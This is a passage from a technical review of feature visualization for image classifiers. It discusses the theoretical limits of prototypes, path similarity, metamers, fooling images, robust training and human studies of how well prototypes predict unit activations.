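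In this case a regularizer makes the prototype more informative. Suppose that the researcher subtracts λ times the sum of the squared pixel values, like the first penalty in Flovik's recipe. For an affine score with weights w, the best picture is then

x = w / (2λ)

as long as it stays within the allowed brightness range. With λ = 1, the two scores above have the prototypes (0.45, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.45), so the brightness of each pixel shows its weight. Geirhos and colleagues mention that regularization could rescue affine functions in this way. Deep networks are not affine, though, so the rescue doesn't extend to them.

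A known limit on the score's rate of change gives a weaker guarantee. Suppose the score is 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, and can't change by more than 1.5 per unit of x. At x = 0.9 it must be at least 1 − 1.5 × 0.1, or 0.85. The score must be closer to 1 when x is above 2/3 and closer to 0 when x is below 1/3, but between those points it could be closer to either. If the limit is 2 or more, the score at the halfway point could be 0 or 1. Ordinary image classifiers have a much higher limit, because invisible changes to a picture can raise a logit enormously, which is why the bare search produces static. For these classifiers, the guarantee would cover little more than near-copies of the prototype.

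### From the worst case to trained networks

A "No" in the table means that for any function there is another in the same class, with the same highest and lowest points, for which the user's method fails on at least one input. It doesn't mean that the user's predictions usually fail, and the theorems don't show how common such functions are among trained networks. If nearly all trained networks resembled the early network, a user who assumed this would nearly always be right.

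The row about trained networks also relies on a loose definition of training. Geirhos and colleagues count a network as trained if there is some set of data that it fits best, and in the proof they choose the data to suit the function. The inputs are spread evenly over all possible values, which for pictures means static, and the labels are random, with probabilities set by the function. The proof shows that training alone guarantees nothing, but because nobody trains a classifier on such data, it leaves open whether training on photographs might.

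They acknowledge this gap but point out that their counterexamples are very simple functions, which ordinary training could easily produce. Finding out how often training produces such functions would require a much better understanding of training than anyone has, so they leave the question open. Until someone answers it, a user can't know in advance whether their reading of the prototype works for a given network.

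Besides comparing layer by layer how a network processes prototypes and photographs, Geirhos and colleagues report one small test of the theory on a real network. If simple functions are easier to predict from their maxima, then units that behave more like straight lines should be easier for people to understand. The test used results for 84 units in Inception v1 from an earlier study, in which two of them and another colleague had measured how well people could use feature visualizations to tell strongly activating pictures from weakly activating ones. For each unit, Geirhos and colleagues started a search from strongly activating photographs and measured how sharply the gradient turned between steps, since the gradient of an affine function never turns. People did better on units whose gradient turned less in the first few steps, with a correlation of −0.36.

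This is what the theory predicts, but the evidence is thin, and the researchers call the result preliminary. The correlation weakened when they included all 512 steps of the search. A second measure, how far the search strayed from a straight path, had almost no correlation with people's performance (0.02).

Geirhos and colleagues also found that whoever controls a model can make its visualizations misleading while barely changing how it handles ordinary pictures, so worst cases matter more when the auditor doesn't trust the developer.

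### What a test set guarantees

Tagade and Rumbelow reply that no other evaluation method offers such a guarantee either. Two models can perform identically on a test set and still differ on some future input. They therefore regard prototypes as a complement to test sets, not a "magic bullet".

Tagade and Rumbelow don't dispute the proof, and they say they can't formally prove that prototypes will be consistently useful. They argue that the standard is too demanding, which is true for predictions about every possible input. But a test set provides a weaker guarantee that a maximum doesn't. If the test photographs are a random sample of the pictures the model will receive, the share of correct predictions in the sample is probably close to the share overall.

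Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply this reasoning to claims about units, such as "this unit is active exactly when the picture contains a dog". Let n be the number of random photographs and δ the acceptable risk of being misled. With probability at least 1 − δ, the measured accuracy of the claim differs from its true accuracy by no more than

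margin = √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

With a 5% risk, the margin is 4.3 percentage points for 1,000 photographs and 1.4 points for 10,000. The best of many descriptions may fit the sample by luck, so Yan and colleagues divide δ by the number of candidates. With 1,000 candidates and 10,000 photographs, the margin grows to 2.3 points. No such margin exists for a prediction based on the maximum alone, since the scores of the two dumbbell networks differ by 0.9 when averaged over all values of x.

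The formula holds wherever the claim came from, provided that the user settles on it before drawing the sample. An auditor can therefore take a guess from a prototype and give it a guarantee by testing it. The test has to be large enough, however. With only 50 photographs per group, Tagade and Rumbelow's comparison of academic gowns has a margin of 19 points for each group, more than the gap they found. (Their internet photographs were also not a random sample of the pictures a model will receive.)

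Test sets are weakest on rare cases. If one picture in 1,000 contains the concept, a sample of 10,000 has only about ten examples. An estimate of the share of those examples that activate the unit then has a margin of error of 43 percentage points, which makes it nearly useless. A prototype could help by suggesting which rare pictures to collect, much as the search on Pythia's "example" neuron found the misspelling "exmaple". Geirhos and colleagues recommend feature visualization for exploring a network but not for confirming a claim about it. Using prototypes this way is close to what Tagade and Rumbelow mean by a complement.

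### The most typical input and the most certain one

The theorems ignore which inputs are common and which never occur. Taking this into account reveals a more specific problem with maximizing a classifier's certainty. Suppose that inputs are single numbers from two equally common classes. Class A follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0, class B follows one with mean 2, and both have variance 1. The best possible classifier then gives

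probability of A = 1 / (1 + exp(2x − 2))

The most typical member of A is 0, where the probability of A is 0.88. At −3 the probability is 0.9997, even though inputs near −3 are only about 1% as common in class A as inputs near 0. Inputs farther left become rarer in both classes, but faster in B, so the probability of A keeps rising and has no maximum. A search for the input with the highest probability therefore keeps moving left, toward inputs that practically never occur.

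Whether maximizing the logit solves this depends on the network. Softmax, the formula that turns logits into probabilities, depends only on the differences between logits. One network could compute −x²/2 as its logit for A and −(x − 2)²/2 for B. Another could compute 2 − 2x for A and 0 for B. In both cases A leads by 2 − 2x, so the two networks give identical probabilities for every input. But the logit for A is highest at x = 0, the typical member, in the first network, while in the second it keeps rising as x decreases, so the search again moves left without end.

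This is true of such classifiers in general. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) shows that the gradients of logits can take any form without affecting the classifier's probabilities. It also shows that the logits can be read as an implicit model of how common each input is within a class, as in the network whose logit for A peaks at 0. Ordinary training does not require that model to be accurate. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) finds that shifts common to all logits still track a picture's contrast and sharpness. Because the training objective does not constrain such shifts, the paper attributes this to a bias of the training procedure. If a logit's prototype looks typical, the same kind of bias may be the reason.

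Real networks can also become more certain as inputs become more extreme. Many use ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) shows that these classifiers are almost always highly confident about inputs far from anything they trained on. A ReLU network consists of affine pieces, and far enough out in any one direction, a single piece applies from then on, so each logit changes at a constant rate. With two classes, if one logit gains on the other by just 0.1 per unit of distance, its lead grows by 10 over 100 units, and a lead of 10 means a probability above 0.9999.

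Pixels have a maximum brightness, so a picture can't be infinitely far from the training data. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that this limits confidence, but the limit can be very close to 100%. Changing the network helps more. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class designed to score highest far from the data, and proves that confidence in the original classes then can't become arbitrarily high. This helps someone building a classifier, but not an auditor who receives one without the extra class.

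The input that produces the strongest response need not be the clearest example either. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applies activation maximization to a model of the brain's responses, targeting a region known to respond to faces. Several searches started from different points, and the search that produced the cleanest face did not reach the highest activation among them.

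### Sampling instead of maximizing

In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) build the distribution of natural images into the theory. They argue that any single best picture can be misleading, even when the choice accounts for how common each picture is. For example, in pictures of static, every pixel varies independently around mid-gray according to a bell curve. The most probable picture is uniformly gray, but every picture sampled in practice looks like static.

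They therefore replace the single picture with a collection. It must reach a chosen average activation while differing as little as possible from natural images. If p(x) is how common a picture is and s(x) is its activation, the solution is

q(x) = p(x) · exp(β · s(x)) / Z

where q(x) is how often the picture should appear in the collection, β sets how strongly activation counts, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the example with two classes, take the members of A as the natural inputs and 2 − 2x as the activation. With β at 0.5, the collection follows a normal distribution with mean −1 and variance 1. It has moved away from class B, but it hasn't run off to infinity.

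Samples can also distinguish functions that share a maximum. If all values of x are equally common and β is 10, about 41% of the samples for the early dumbbell network have less than half of the dumbbell visible, compared with about 0.5% for the late network. Anyone who knew p and q exactly could calculate the activation of every picture, up to a constant. But a person sees only a handful of samples. Nobody knows the exact distribution of natural images either, so Zhou and colleagues use an image generator as a stand-in for it.

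They prove that no other collection with the same average activation is closer to natural images. The proof doesn't guarantee that the collection helps anyone predict the model. In their study, four people and two AI models rated, from 1 to 4, how clearly sets of four pictures showed a shared concept for each of 100 features. The people gave the new method an average of 2.92, compared with 1.92 for a form of activation maximization. But the raters didn't have to predict how strongly any new picture would activate a feature.

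Favoring natural-looking pictures, like using regularizers, can hide features that a model relies on, as both Zhou and colleagues and *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) acknowledge.

Guarantees that cover every input of an existing deep network remain a goal. Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) set out a research agenda for reaching it in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*. They propose to adapt renormalization, which physicists use to work out which fine details of a system they can ignore at larger scales, to put an upper limit on how much the details left out of an explanation could change the model's behavior. A low enough limit would rule out functions that match the explanation but behave very differently elsewhere, as a low rate of change does in the table.

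## Whether a network processes prototypes as it processes real images

No theorem guarantees that a prototype predicts a network's behavior, but researchers can look inside the network for evidence that a particular prototype does. If a network recognizes cats by their paws and ears, a photograph of a cat activates its units for paws and ears, and a good prototype of a cat should activate them too. A prototype that gets a high cat score by activating other units may reveal little about how the network classifies cats. Geirhos and colleagues turned this idea into a test called path similarity, which measures how similar two inputs' activations are at each layer.

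### Path similarity

To compare two pictures at one layer, they record every unit's activation for each picture, rank the units from most to least active, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings. Suppose a layer has four units. One photograph of a cat gives them activations of 8, 5, 2 and 0, and another gives them 30, 40, 10 and 5. Only the top two units have swapped places, so the correlation is 0.8. A prototype gives them 0, 90, 3 and 60, and its correlation with the first photograph is −0.4. Since only the order counts, a prototype whose activations were all ten times as high as a photograph's would have a correlation of 1 with it.

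Any two pictures have something in common, so the raw correlation is hard to interpret. Geirhos and colleagues therefore rescale it:

path similarity = (p − d) / (s − d)

Here p is the average correlation between the prototype and photographs of its class, s is the average between two photographs of the same class, and d is the average between photographs of different classes. For a cat prototype, a score of 1 means it is as similar to photographs of cats as they are to each other, and a score of 0 means it is only as similar to them as photographs of other classes are.

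Geirhos and colleagues tested Inception v1 on ten random classes, with ten feature visualizations per class made by a standard method. The score was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers. It rose in the last third, as expected, because the search maximizes the last layer's output. Two other measures of correlation gave the same result. They conclude that these visualizations do not explain how the network processes natural images. They accept that a visualization may differ from photographs in low-level features such as edges, but the score was also low in middle layers, which earlier research had described as responding to parts of objects.

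A reviewer suggested that the visualizations might fail because they look unlike the training data. Geirhos and colleagues tested this with two other collections of photographs, one of which contains no ImageNet classes. In both, photographs of the same class were more similar to each other than the visualizations were to ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. So an ordinary change of subject matter doesn't explain the result, though the visualizations may be much further from the training data than any photograph.

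The rescaling can exaggerate small differences. If s is 0.42 and d is 0.40, a change of 0.01 in p moves the score by half the scale. Geirhos and colleagues excluded layers where s and d differed by less than 0.01, a lenient cutoff. When Tagade and Rumbelow plotted the unscaled correlations for the same network, the values were close together in most layers and separated only near the end. The score for any single early layer is therefore weak evidence, and the consistent pattern across many layers is more convincing.

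Geirhos and colleagues also point out that passing the test is necessary but not sufficient for a visualization to be trustworthy. Suppose every training photograph of a cow shows it on grass, and a unit responds only to the grass. A visualization of a realistic cow on grass would pass, because it activates the network's units for cows and grass just as the photographs do, but it would lead an auditor to think the unit detects cows. A visualization of a dumbbell with an arm attached could likewise pass whether or not the network uses the arm.

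### Prototype Generation

Tagade and Rumbelow designed their method, Prototype Generation, to produce pictures that pass. As well as having a high logit, a prototype must cause activations that are closer to the average for its class than those of any single photograph. They measure closeness by rank correlation and by the sum of the absolute differences between activations, which also registers whether the prototype's activations are too strong. The search has three parts:

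1. Start with random pixels and adjust them until the network considers all classes about equally likely.
2. Before each further step, randomly rescale the picture to between 0.7 and 1.3 times its size, rotate it by up to 180 degrees, and shift it by up to half its width and height.
3. Adjust the pixels to minimize the negative of the class's logit plus a penalty on differences between neighboring pixels.

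The search adjusts pixels directly because Tagade and Rumbelow found that the standard Fourier parameterization made the pictures less representative of the class.

They made prototypes for 11 random ImageNet classes and compared each one's activations with the average activations of 100 photographs from its class. The table shows the rank correlations with that average, before any rescaling and averaged over all layers.

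| Picture | ResNet-18 | Inception v1 |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Photograph of the same class | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Photograph of another class | 0.41 | 0.40 |

On the scale from 0 to 1, these averages put the prototypes at about 1.4 for ResNet-18 and 1.6 for Inception v1. For three classes, Tagade and Rumbelow also give the correlations for pictures made by the standard recipe. These ranged from 0.22 to 0.33, lower than the average for photographs of the wrong class. The new method is a large improvement by this measure, but its prototypes didn't fully meet its own definition, because the rank condition held in 38 of ResNet-18's 67 layers and 147 of Inception v1's 224.

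Prototypes can score above 1 without being more natural than photographs, because an average is unlike most of the things that go into it. If half the photographs of goldfish show a single fish on the left and half show one on the right, the average activations include a fish on both sides. A picture with two fish would be closer to this average than any of the photographs, even though none of them shows two fish.

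A more serious objection is that Tagade and Rumbelow used path similarity to choose their regularizers. They tried 125 combinations of scaling, rotation and shifting on the goldfish class in ResNet-18, and kept the one with the highest similarity. Goldfish was not among the 11 test classes, and the same settings worked on Inception v1, so the high scores are not just a lucky fit to one class. But the score is no longer an independent check, because the method would have kept any setting that raised it, including one that made prototypes copy the typical background of a class. The best five combinations also scored almost the same, between 0.560 and 0.564, even though their maximum rotations ranged from 30 to 180 degrees, so the score gives little reason to prefer one of the five resulting pictures.

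Other methods also optimize for this similarity. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) starts from a photograph instead of noise and changes it to raise a logit, with a penalty for moving the activations in one layer away from the photograph's. Its pictures also score above 1, and the paper calls them "supernatural". Without the penalty, the pictures drift toward ordinary feature visualizations, and if the penalty is too strong, similarity stays high in the early layers but falls in the later ones.

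A picture made this way can mislead. In one of the paper's examples, the search added features of a school bus to a photograph of an iguana to raise the "school bus" logit, although this logit was among those that the iguana lowered most. A viewer might conclude that the network had seen something like a bus in the iguana. The paper therefore combines its pictures with a map of which regions of the original photograph affected the logit. It also warns that the penalty may hide spurious features.

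In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) match distributions of activations instead of maximizing. They record how each channel's activations are distributed for photographs of a class, then adjust a picture until its activations have a similar distribution. ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18, assigned 99.9% of the resulting pictures to the intended class. The figure was only 21.3% for pictures made by the standard recipe and 29.4% for those made by MACO, a more recent version of it, even though both methods maximize the logit of the intended class. Görgün and colleagues attribute the low figures to irrelevant features in the pictures that lead the network to other classes.

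This check is simpler than path similarity, and failing it is a worse sign, because we would expect a network to label its own ideal dumbbell "dumbbell". But VITAL's success is partly a result of its design, which matches the activations of real photographs. If grass appears in most photographs of cows, this matching will tend to put grass in the picture, whether or not the network uses grass to recognize cows. Görgün and colleagues recognize this problem for units inside the network and reduce it by weighting each activation by its estimated relevance to the unit. VITAL also needs photographs of the class, which an auditor may not have, while Tagade and Rumbelow's search needs none once someone has chosen its settings.

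### From similarity to prediction

An independent check on Prototype Generation is whether its pictures lead to correct predictions, which is why the tests on academic gowns and mortarboards matter. Each test compared the accuracy of ResNet-18 on two groups of photographs. The standard error of such a gap, which is roughly how much it would vary by luck from one sample to another, is

√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

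where p₁ and p₂ are the shares labeled correctly and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of photographs. For the gown test, with 50 photographs per group, it is 9.4 percentage points, so the gap of 12.5 points between lighter-skinned and darker-skinned people is about 1.3 standard errors. If skin color made no difference, a gap at least this large would still occur nearly one time in five. The reported percentages would fit groups of 40 better, with 29 and 24 correct, and the gap would then be only 1.2 standard errors. The average probability of "academic gown" also differed in the predicted direction, 0.62 against 0.54, but it comes from the same photographs.

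Tagade and Rumbelow don't state the group sizes for the mortarboard test. If each group had about 40 photographs, the 22-point drop when a face was present would be about 2.6 standard errors, and luck alone would produce a gap that large about one time in a hundred. They made sure that nobody in these photographs was wearing a gown, which rules out the most obvious alternative explanation, but not all of them. A photograph with a face probably also shows hair and shoulders, and the cap may take up less of the picture. Adding a face to a photograph of a cap, and changing nothing else, would separate these possibilities.

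Both tests are well designed, because Tagade and Rumbelow made predictions that the photographs could have proved wrong. However, the tests don't show that path similarity made the prototypes useful. To show that, someone would also have to make predictions from the standard recipe's pictures. If those pictures also showed a face above the gown and little or no face under the mortarboard, they would have led to the same predictions despite their low similarity.

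### Pictures that only the network recognizes

Path similarity is most useful when a prototype looks right but the network may not process it in the usual way. Conversely, the network classifies some pictures with near certainty even though people can't tell what they are supposed to be.

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, produced such pictures mainly with an evolutionary algorithm. For each class, it keeps the picture that the network has given the highest probability so far. It picks one of these pictures, changes it at random and runs the network on the result. If the new picture gets a higher probability for any class than the picture kept for that class, it replaces that picture. The algorithm needs only the network's outputs, not its gradients.

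They represented the pictures in two ways. In the direct version, every pixel varied independently, which produced static. In the indirect version, a small network calculated each pixel's color from its position, which produced regular patterns with symmetry and repetition. People had previously used this method to evolve recognizable pictures by choosing the ones they liked, so it could draw objects.

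Both versions quickly found unrecognizable pictures that a handwritten-digit classifier with an error rate under 1% labeled with 99.99% confidence. AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier, was harder to fool with static. After 20,000 rounds, its median confidence across the 1,000 classes was about 22%, although pictures for 45 classes reached at least 99%. With regular patterns, the median reached 88% after 5,000 rounds, similar to AlexNet's confidence on photographs. Nguyen and colleagues had hoped that the pictures would be recognizable.

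They also tried to fix the problem by retraining the networks with the fooling pictures as an extra class. This didn't help the digit classifier, even after 15 rounds of finding new pictures and retraining. For AlexNet, the median confidence of newly evolved pictures fell from 88% to 12%. But the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognizable pictures from the earlier project in the fooling class. It had learned to detect the style of the drawing algorithm, so the fall in confidence doesn't show that its concepts of starfish and baseballs had improved.

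### Metamers

Fooling pictures come from maximizing a score, so they may only show what happens at the extremes. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) found unrecognizable pictures without maximizing a score. They recorded the activations that a photograph causes at one layer, then started from noise and adjusted it until it caused nearly the same activations there. They call the result a model metamer, after metamers in color vision, which are physically different lights that look the same color to people.

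If two pictures produce the same activations at one layer, they produce the same activations at every later layer, because everything the later layers receive comes through that one. (In networks with connections that skip layers, Feather and colleagues matched activations only at points where all the connections meet.) So from that layer on, the network processes the metamer as it processes the photograph, and gives both the same label. Activations at earlier layers can differ, because later layers may discard information. For instance, if a network ignores the direction a dog is facing, a metamer of a dog facing left could show it facing right.

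About twenty people then sorted the metamers from five standard ImageNet networks into 16 categories. They recognized metamers from early layers well, but for the last layers their accuracy fell nearly to the roughly 6% expected from guessing. Many of these metamers looked like noise. Results were similar for five networks trained on larger image collections, for networks trained without labels, and for two networks that recognize spoken words. Metamers from networks trained to rely less on texture were no easier to recognize.

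High path similarity in the late layers, where most of the separation between classes occurs, doesn't mean that a picture contains anything a person could use. A late-layer metamer has almost perfect similarity to a photograph from the matched layer on, but a person may still see only noise. A metamer matched only at the end might not score well in Tagade and Rumbelow's table, however, because the table's averages cover all layers.

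Feather and colleagues also showed each network's metamers to other networks. Those networks generally couldn't recognize late-layer metamers from a standard ResNet-50 either, and across all the metamers, they largely recognized the same ones that people did. Much of what a network ignores is therefore specific to that network, and the task doesn't require ignoring it.

*Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) takes advantage of this by matching several networks at once, switching between them every few steps. The resulting metamers can look natural and be recognizable, even for late layers. This is useful for studying what the networks share, but less so for auditing one network, because the peculiarities it removes may be the flaws the auditor is looking for.

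The search method also affects how strange the pictures look. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) uses a gradient-free search to find pictures that a network treats as equivalent to a photograph. For the late layers of standard networks, other networks recognized these pictures far more often than they recognized metamers, even though the pictures were further from the original photograph. A late layer therefore treats both recognizable and unrecognizable pictures as equivalent to a photograph, and a search that starts from noise tends to find the unrecognizable ones. Feather and colleagues acknowledge that their search may not sample a network's metamers evenly. Noisy metamers therefore show that a network treats some noise as equivalent to a photograph, but they do not show that most of the pictures it treats this way are noise.

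### What robust training changes

The most effective remedy that Feather and colleagues tested was adversarial training. At each step, an algorithm finds a small change to a picture that pushes the network toward a wrong label, and the network learns to give the changed picture its correct label. Networks trained this way are called robust because such changes affect them less.

People recognized the late-layer metamers of all five robust image networks better than those of standard networks. Training with random changes of the same size did not help. Adding a smoothness penalty to the search for metamers of a standard AlexNet, which changes the pictures found but not the network, helped less than adversarial training did. People still recognized the robust networks' late-layer metamers less well than photographs. The 16 fixed options probably made the metamers seem clearer than they were,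 since a person can sometimes choose correctly from a badly distorted picture.

It is not clear why adversarial training helps. Across 26 networks, robustness and the recognizability of metamers had a correlation of 0.73, but most of this came from the difference between networks with and without adversarial training. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was only 0.31, which could be due to chance. Feather and colleagues also compared two modified versions of AlexNet that were about equally robust. The version that blurred its signals slightly before reducing their resolution had much more recognizable metamers than the version that began with filters modeled on the visual cortex. A developer who wants readable prototypes therefore can't rely on a robustness score to choose a network.

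Geirhos and colleagues also found that the activations caused by prototypes were closer to those caused by photographs in a robustly trained ResNet-50 than in a standard network. For some units, a photograph caused a slightly higher activation than the feature visualization. But a small classifier could still easily tell the visualizations from photographs. It had learned to separate photographs from a standard network's visualizations, and it was 99.2% accurate on the robust network's visualizations without further training.

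Robust training helps an auditor mainly by making the network's rule more like a person's, so the auditor is more likely to notice which features of a prototype affect the network's output. The benefit applies only to the network that was trained this way. If a company uses a standard network, the clear prototypes of a robust copy are evidence about the copy, not about the network in use.

### Are unreadable pictures faithful?

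One response to fooling pictures is that they are accurate prototypes of concepts that differ from ours. If a concept is the rule by which a network sorts inputs, then static that AlexNet labels "lion" with 99% confidence falls under AlexNet's concept of a lion. Anyone who rejects the picture because it doesn't look like a lion is assuming that the network classifies images as people do, which the audit was supposed to test.

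Nguyen and colleagues provide some support for this view. Many of their regular patterns contain a feature of the class that is recognizable, at least to someone who knows the label. The "baseball" has red stitching on white, the "starfish" has orange on blue, and the "remote control" has a grid of buttons. In many patterns with repeated elements, removing some copies slightly lowered the network's confidence. Nguyen and colleagues infer that the network relies more on parts and textures than on an object's overall arrangement, because otherwise a picture with far too many buttons should score lower.

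The patterns also fool other networks. A second AlexNet, which differed from the first only in its random starting weights, gave the same label to 64% of the pictures evolved on the first. Between AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which has a different architecture, the figure was 17% in one direction and 21% in the other. With 1,000 classes, chance agreement would be around 0.1%, so many of the pictures must contain something that both networks learned from the photographs. But about 80% did not transfer to the other architecture, and those may depend on features that a single network happened to learn.

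Even a picture that falls under a network's concept can have low fidelity, because fidelity depends on predictions about new inputs. From a prototype of red stitching on white, someone could predict that the network should have trouble with a baseball whose stitching is hidden, and might mistake a white cushion with red seams for a baseball. They could then test this on photographs, as Tagade and Rumbelow did with mortarboards. No one can make such a prediction from static, because no one can tell what in it the network responds to. Likewise, a metamer that looks like noise is evidence that the network ignores the differences between the noise and the photograph, but a person can't see what the two have in common.

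A very strong response doesn't make a picture more informative. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, an optimized picture activated the modeled face region about four times as strongly as a portrait photograph did. The paper cautions that this does not mean the model treats the picture as a face in any everyday sense.

How much unreadable pictures matter depends on which inputs concern the auditor. Static is irrelevant to a classifier that sorts holiday photographs, because nobody will submit any. But Nguyen and colleagues describe a security camera that relies on face recognition. An intruder could show it a pattern that the network accepts as an authorized face, and a guard nearby might not realize anything was wrong. For someone auditing that camera, an unreadable picture is an input the network may receive, and the auditor already knows how the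 network responds to it.

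## Whether prototypes help people predict a model

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested whether people could predict a unit's activations. They showed people pictures that activate the unit strongly or weakly, then asked which of two new photographs activates it more. Measures such as path similarity compare activations without asking people to make predictions.

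Borowski and colleagues used Inception v1, and each unit was a channel whose activation they averaged over the whole picture. A participant saw nine strongly activating pictures on one side of the screen and nine weakly activating ones on the other. These pictures were either feature visualizations made by the standard recipe or real photographs, which the researchers had meant as a simple baseline. The two new photographs in the middle came from ImageNet, one from those that activate the unit most and the other from those that activate it least. A participant who guessed would be right half the time.

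| Pictures at the sides | Correct with visualizations | Correct with photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Nine strong, nine weak (10 people) | 82% | 92% |
| Nine strong, nine weak (23 other people) | 72% | 91% |
| One strong, none weak (the same 23 people) | 65% | 73% |

With no pictures at the sides, people did little better than guessing. Visualizations raised their score by roughly 30 percentage points in the first experiment, and photographs raised it more. In the second experiment, the score with visualizations was ten points lower while the score with photographs was almost the same, so 82% may be a generous estimate for visualizations.

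In the first experiment, people also gave their correct answers 3.7 seconds faster on average with photographs and were highly confident much more often. Photographs were more helpful in most layers. In the second experiment, people familiar with image networks did no better than people who weren't. Scores were similar for random units and units chosen because their visualizations looked especially clear.

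Participants disagreed about how intuitive the visualizations were, and a few found them exhausting to work out. Borowski and colleagues looked through the trials and were often surprised that people had chosen correctly. They write that "the reasons for this are unclear to us".

### Covering part of a photograph

One possible reason is that people can answer correctly without knowing what the unit responds to. For example, if a unit responds to the fingers of anglers holding up a tench, the nine photographs that activate it most would show anglers with fish, and so would the right answer. A participant who thinks the unit detects fish would still choose correctly.

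Supporters of feature visualization expected it to do better here, because an optimized picture only needs to contain what raises the activation. A photograph of a dog's eye nearly always includes the rest of the dog's face, but a visualization could show the eye alone. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this, again on Inception v1, in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a unit and covered part of each with a plain square, placed to lower the activation as much as possible in one copy and as little as possible in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more.

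The 323 crowd workers in the experiment each saw only one kind of reference picture. Zimmermann and colleagues also calculated how well some simple rules that ignore the unit would do.

| Basis for the choice | Correct |
|---|---|
| Visualizations | 67% |
| Photographs, blurred photographs, or photographs mixed with visualizations | 66–67% |
| No reference pictures | 60% |
| Rule: choose the copy that hides less of the main object | 63% |
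| Rule: choose the copy whose square covers the plainer area | 63% |

The visualizations raised scores by only seven points here, and following a simple rule would have produced about half of that gain. Carelessness among the crowd workers is unlikely to explain the small improvement, since two of the researchers took the test and scored only one to six points higher. The squares were a crude tool, however. They were all the same size, and in some pairs the two copies differed little in activation. People tended to do better when the difference was larger.

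The photographs' lead also disappeared. This suggests that much of it had come from matching whole scenes, which is less useful when both options show the same scene. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a harder test leaves less room for any difference to show. But the result counts against the claim that visualizations are better at isolating what causes a unit's activation.

### Newer networks and harder questions

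Inception v1 dates from 2014, so *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the original task on nine networks. They ranged in size from Inception v1, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million pictures and others on 400 million. More than 1,900 crowd workers gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units, and 76,000 of those responses passed the quality checks.

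With photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time for every network. No network was easier to predict than Inception v1, and the two newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, were slightly harder. Photographs helped more than visualizations on every network for which the researchers made both. They made no visualizations for the vision transformers because there was no accepted method for making them. Visualizations of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 helped more than those of a standard one, which fits the evidence that robust networks have more readable prototypes, but photographs still helped far more.

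The visualizations may have been at a disadvantage on the newer networks because other researchers had tuned the standard recipe mainly on Inception v1. Zimmermann and colleagues adapted only its most important settings to each network, so their results reflect the recipe as well as the networks.

They also made the questions harder for two versions of ResNet-50 by asking about photographs from around the 99th percentile of a unit's activations instead of the most extreme photographs. In a collection the size of ImageNet, about 12,800 photographs would activate the unit more than one at the 99th percentile. People's accuracy fell almost to chance with visualizations as prototypes. It also dropped sharply with photographs as prototypes, and kept falling when the questions used the 95th and 85th percentiles.

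This is roughly what we would expect from the theorems of Geirhos and colleagues, since two functions with the same maximum can differ everywhere below it. Zimmermann and colleagues considered whether the harder questions were unfair, because a unit might respond to one thing at the top of its range and another further down. They found that activations tapered off smoothly, with no separate cluster at the top, and concluded that the questions were fair. But a unit that responds to two things could also have a smooth distribution if its activations for them overlap.

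### Right answers by elimination

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, identified another way to answer correctly without understanding the unit. For example, if the weakly activating photographs all show blue sky and only one of the two new photographs does, the other is probably the answer.

To find out how much this matters, they replaced the strongly activating photographs with ones from the middle of each unit's range, which carry almost no information about it. People should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 (62 people) and 53.6% on the vision transformer ViT-B/32 (46 people). In the 2023 experiment, people had scored 83% on ResNet-50 and 80% on the transformer. Those scores are about 23 points above the new baseline for ResNet-50 and 27 points above it for the transformer, which puts the transformer ahead.

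Elimination could also explain some of the photographs' lead over visualizations, because a weakly activating photograph probably resembles the wrong answer more than a weakly activating visualization does. It can't explain the whole lead, because Borowski and colleagues also found one when people saw a single strongly activating picture and no weakly activating ones.

### Improved visualizations

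The visualizations in these experiments all came from the standard recipe of 2017, and later methods produce more natural pictures. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) introduced MACO. Like Fourier parameterization, MACO treats a picture as a sum of waves. But it fixes the strength of each wave at the average for real photographs, so the search can only change how the waves line up. People recognize objects mostly by that alignment, and the fixed strengths prevent the search from filling the picture with fine static.

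Fel and colleagues tested MACO on the class logits of three networks by covering parts of photographs, as in the 2021 experiment. The 174 participants did significantly better with MACO than with the standard recipe, which didn't help detectably more than seeing no pictures. The vision transformer was the hardest of the three networks to predict. MACO is evidently an improvement, but no group in this experiment was given real photographs as an aid to prediction, and Fel and colleagues mention earlier research in which photographs were more useful.

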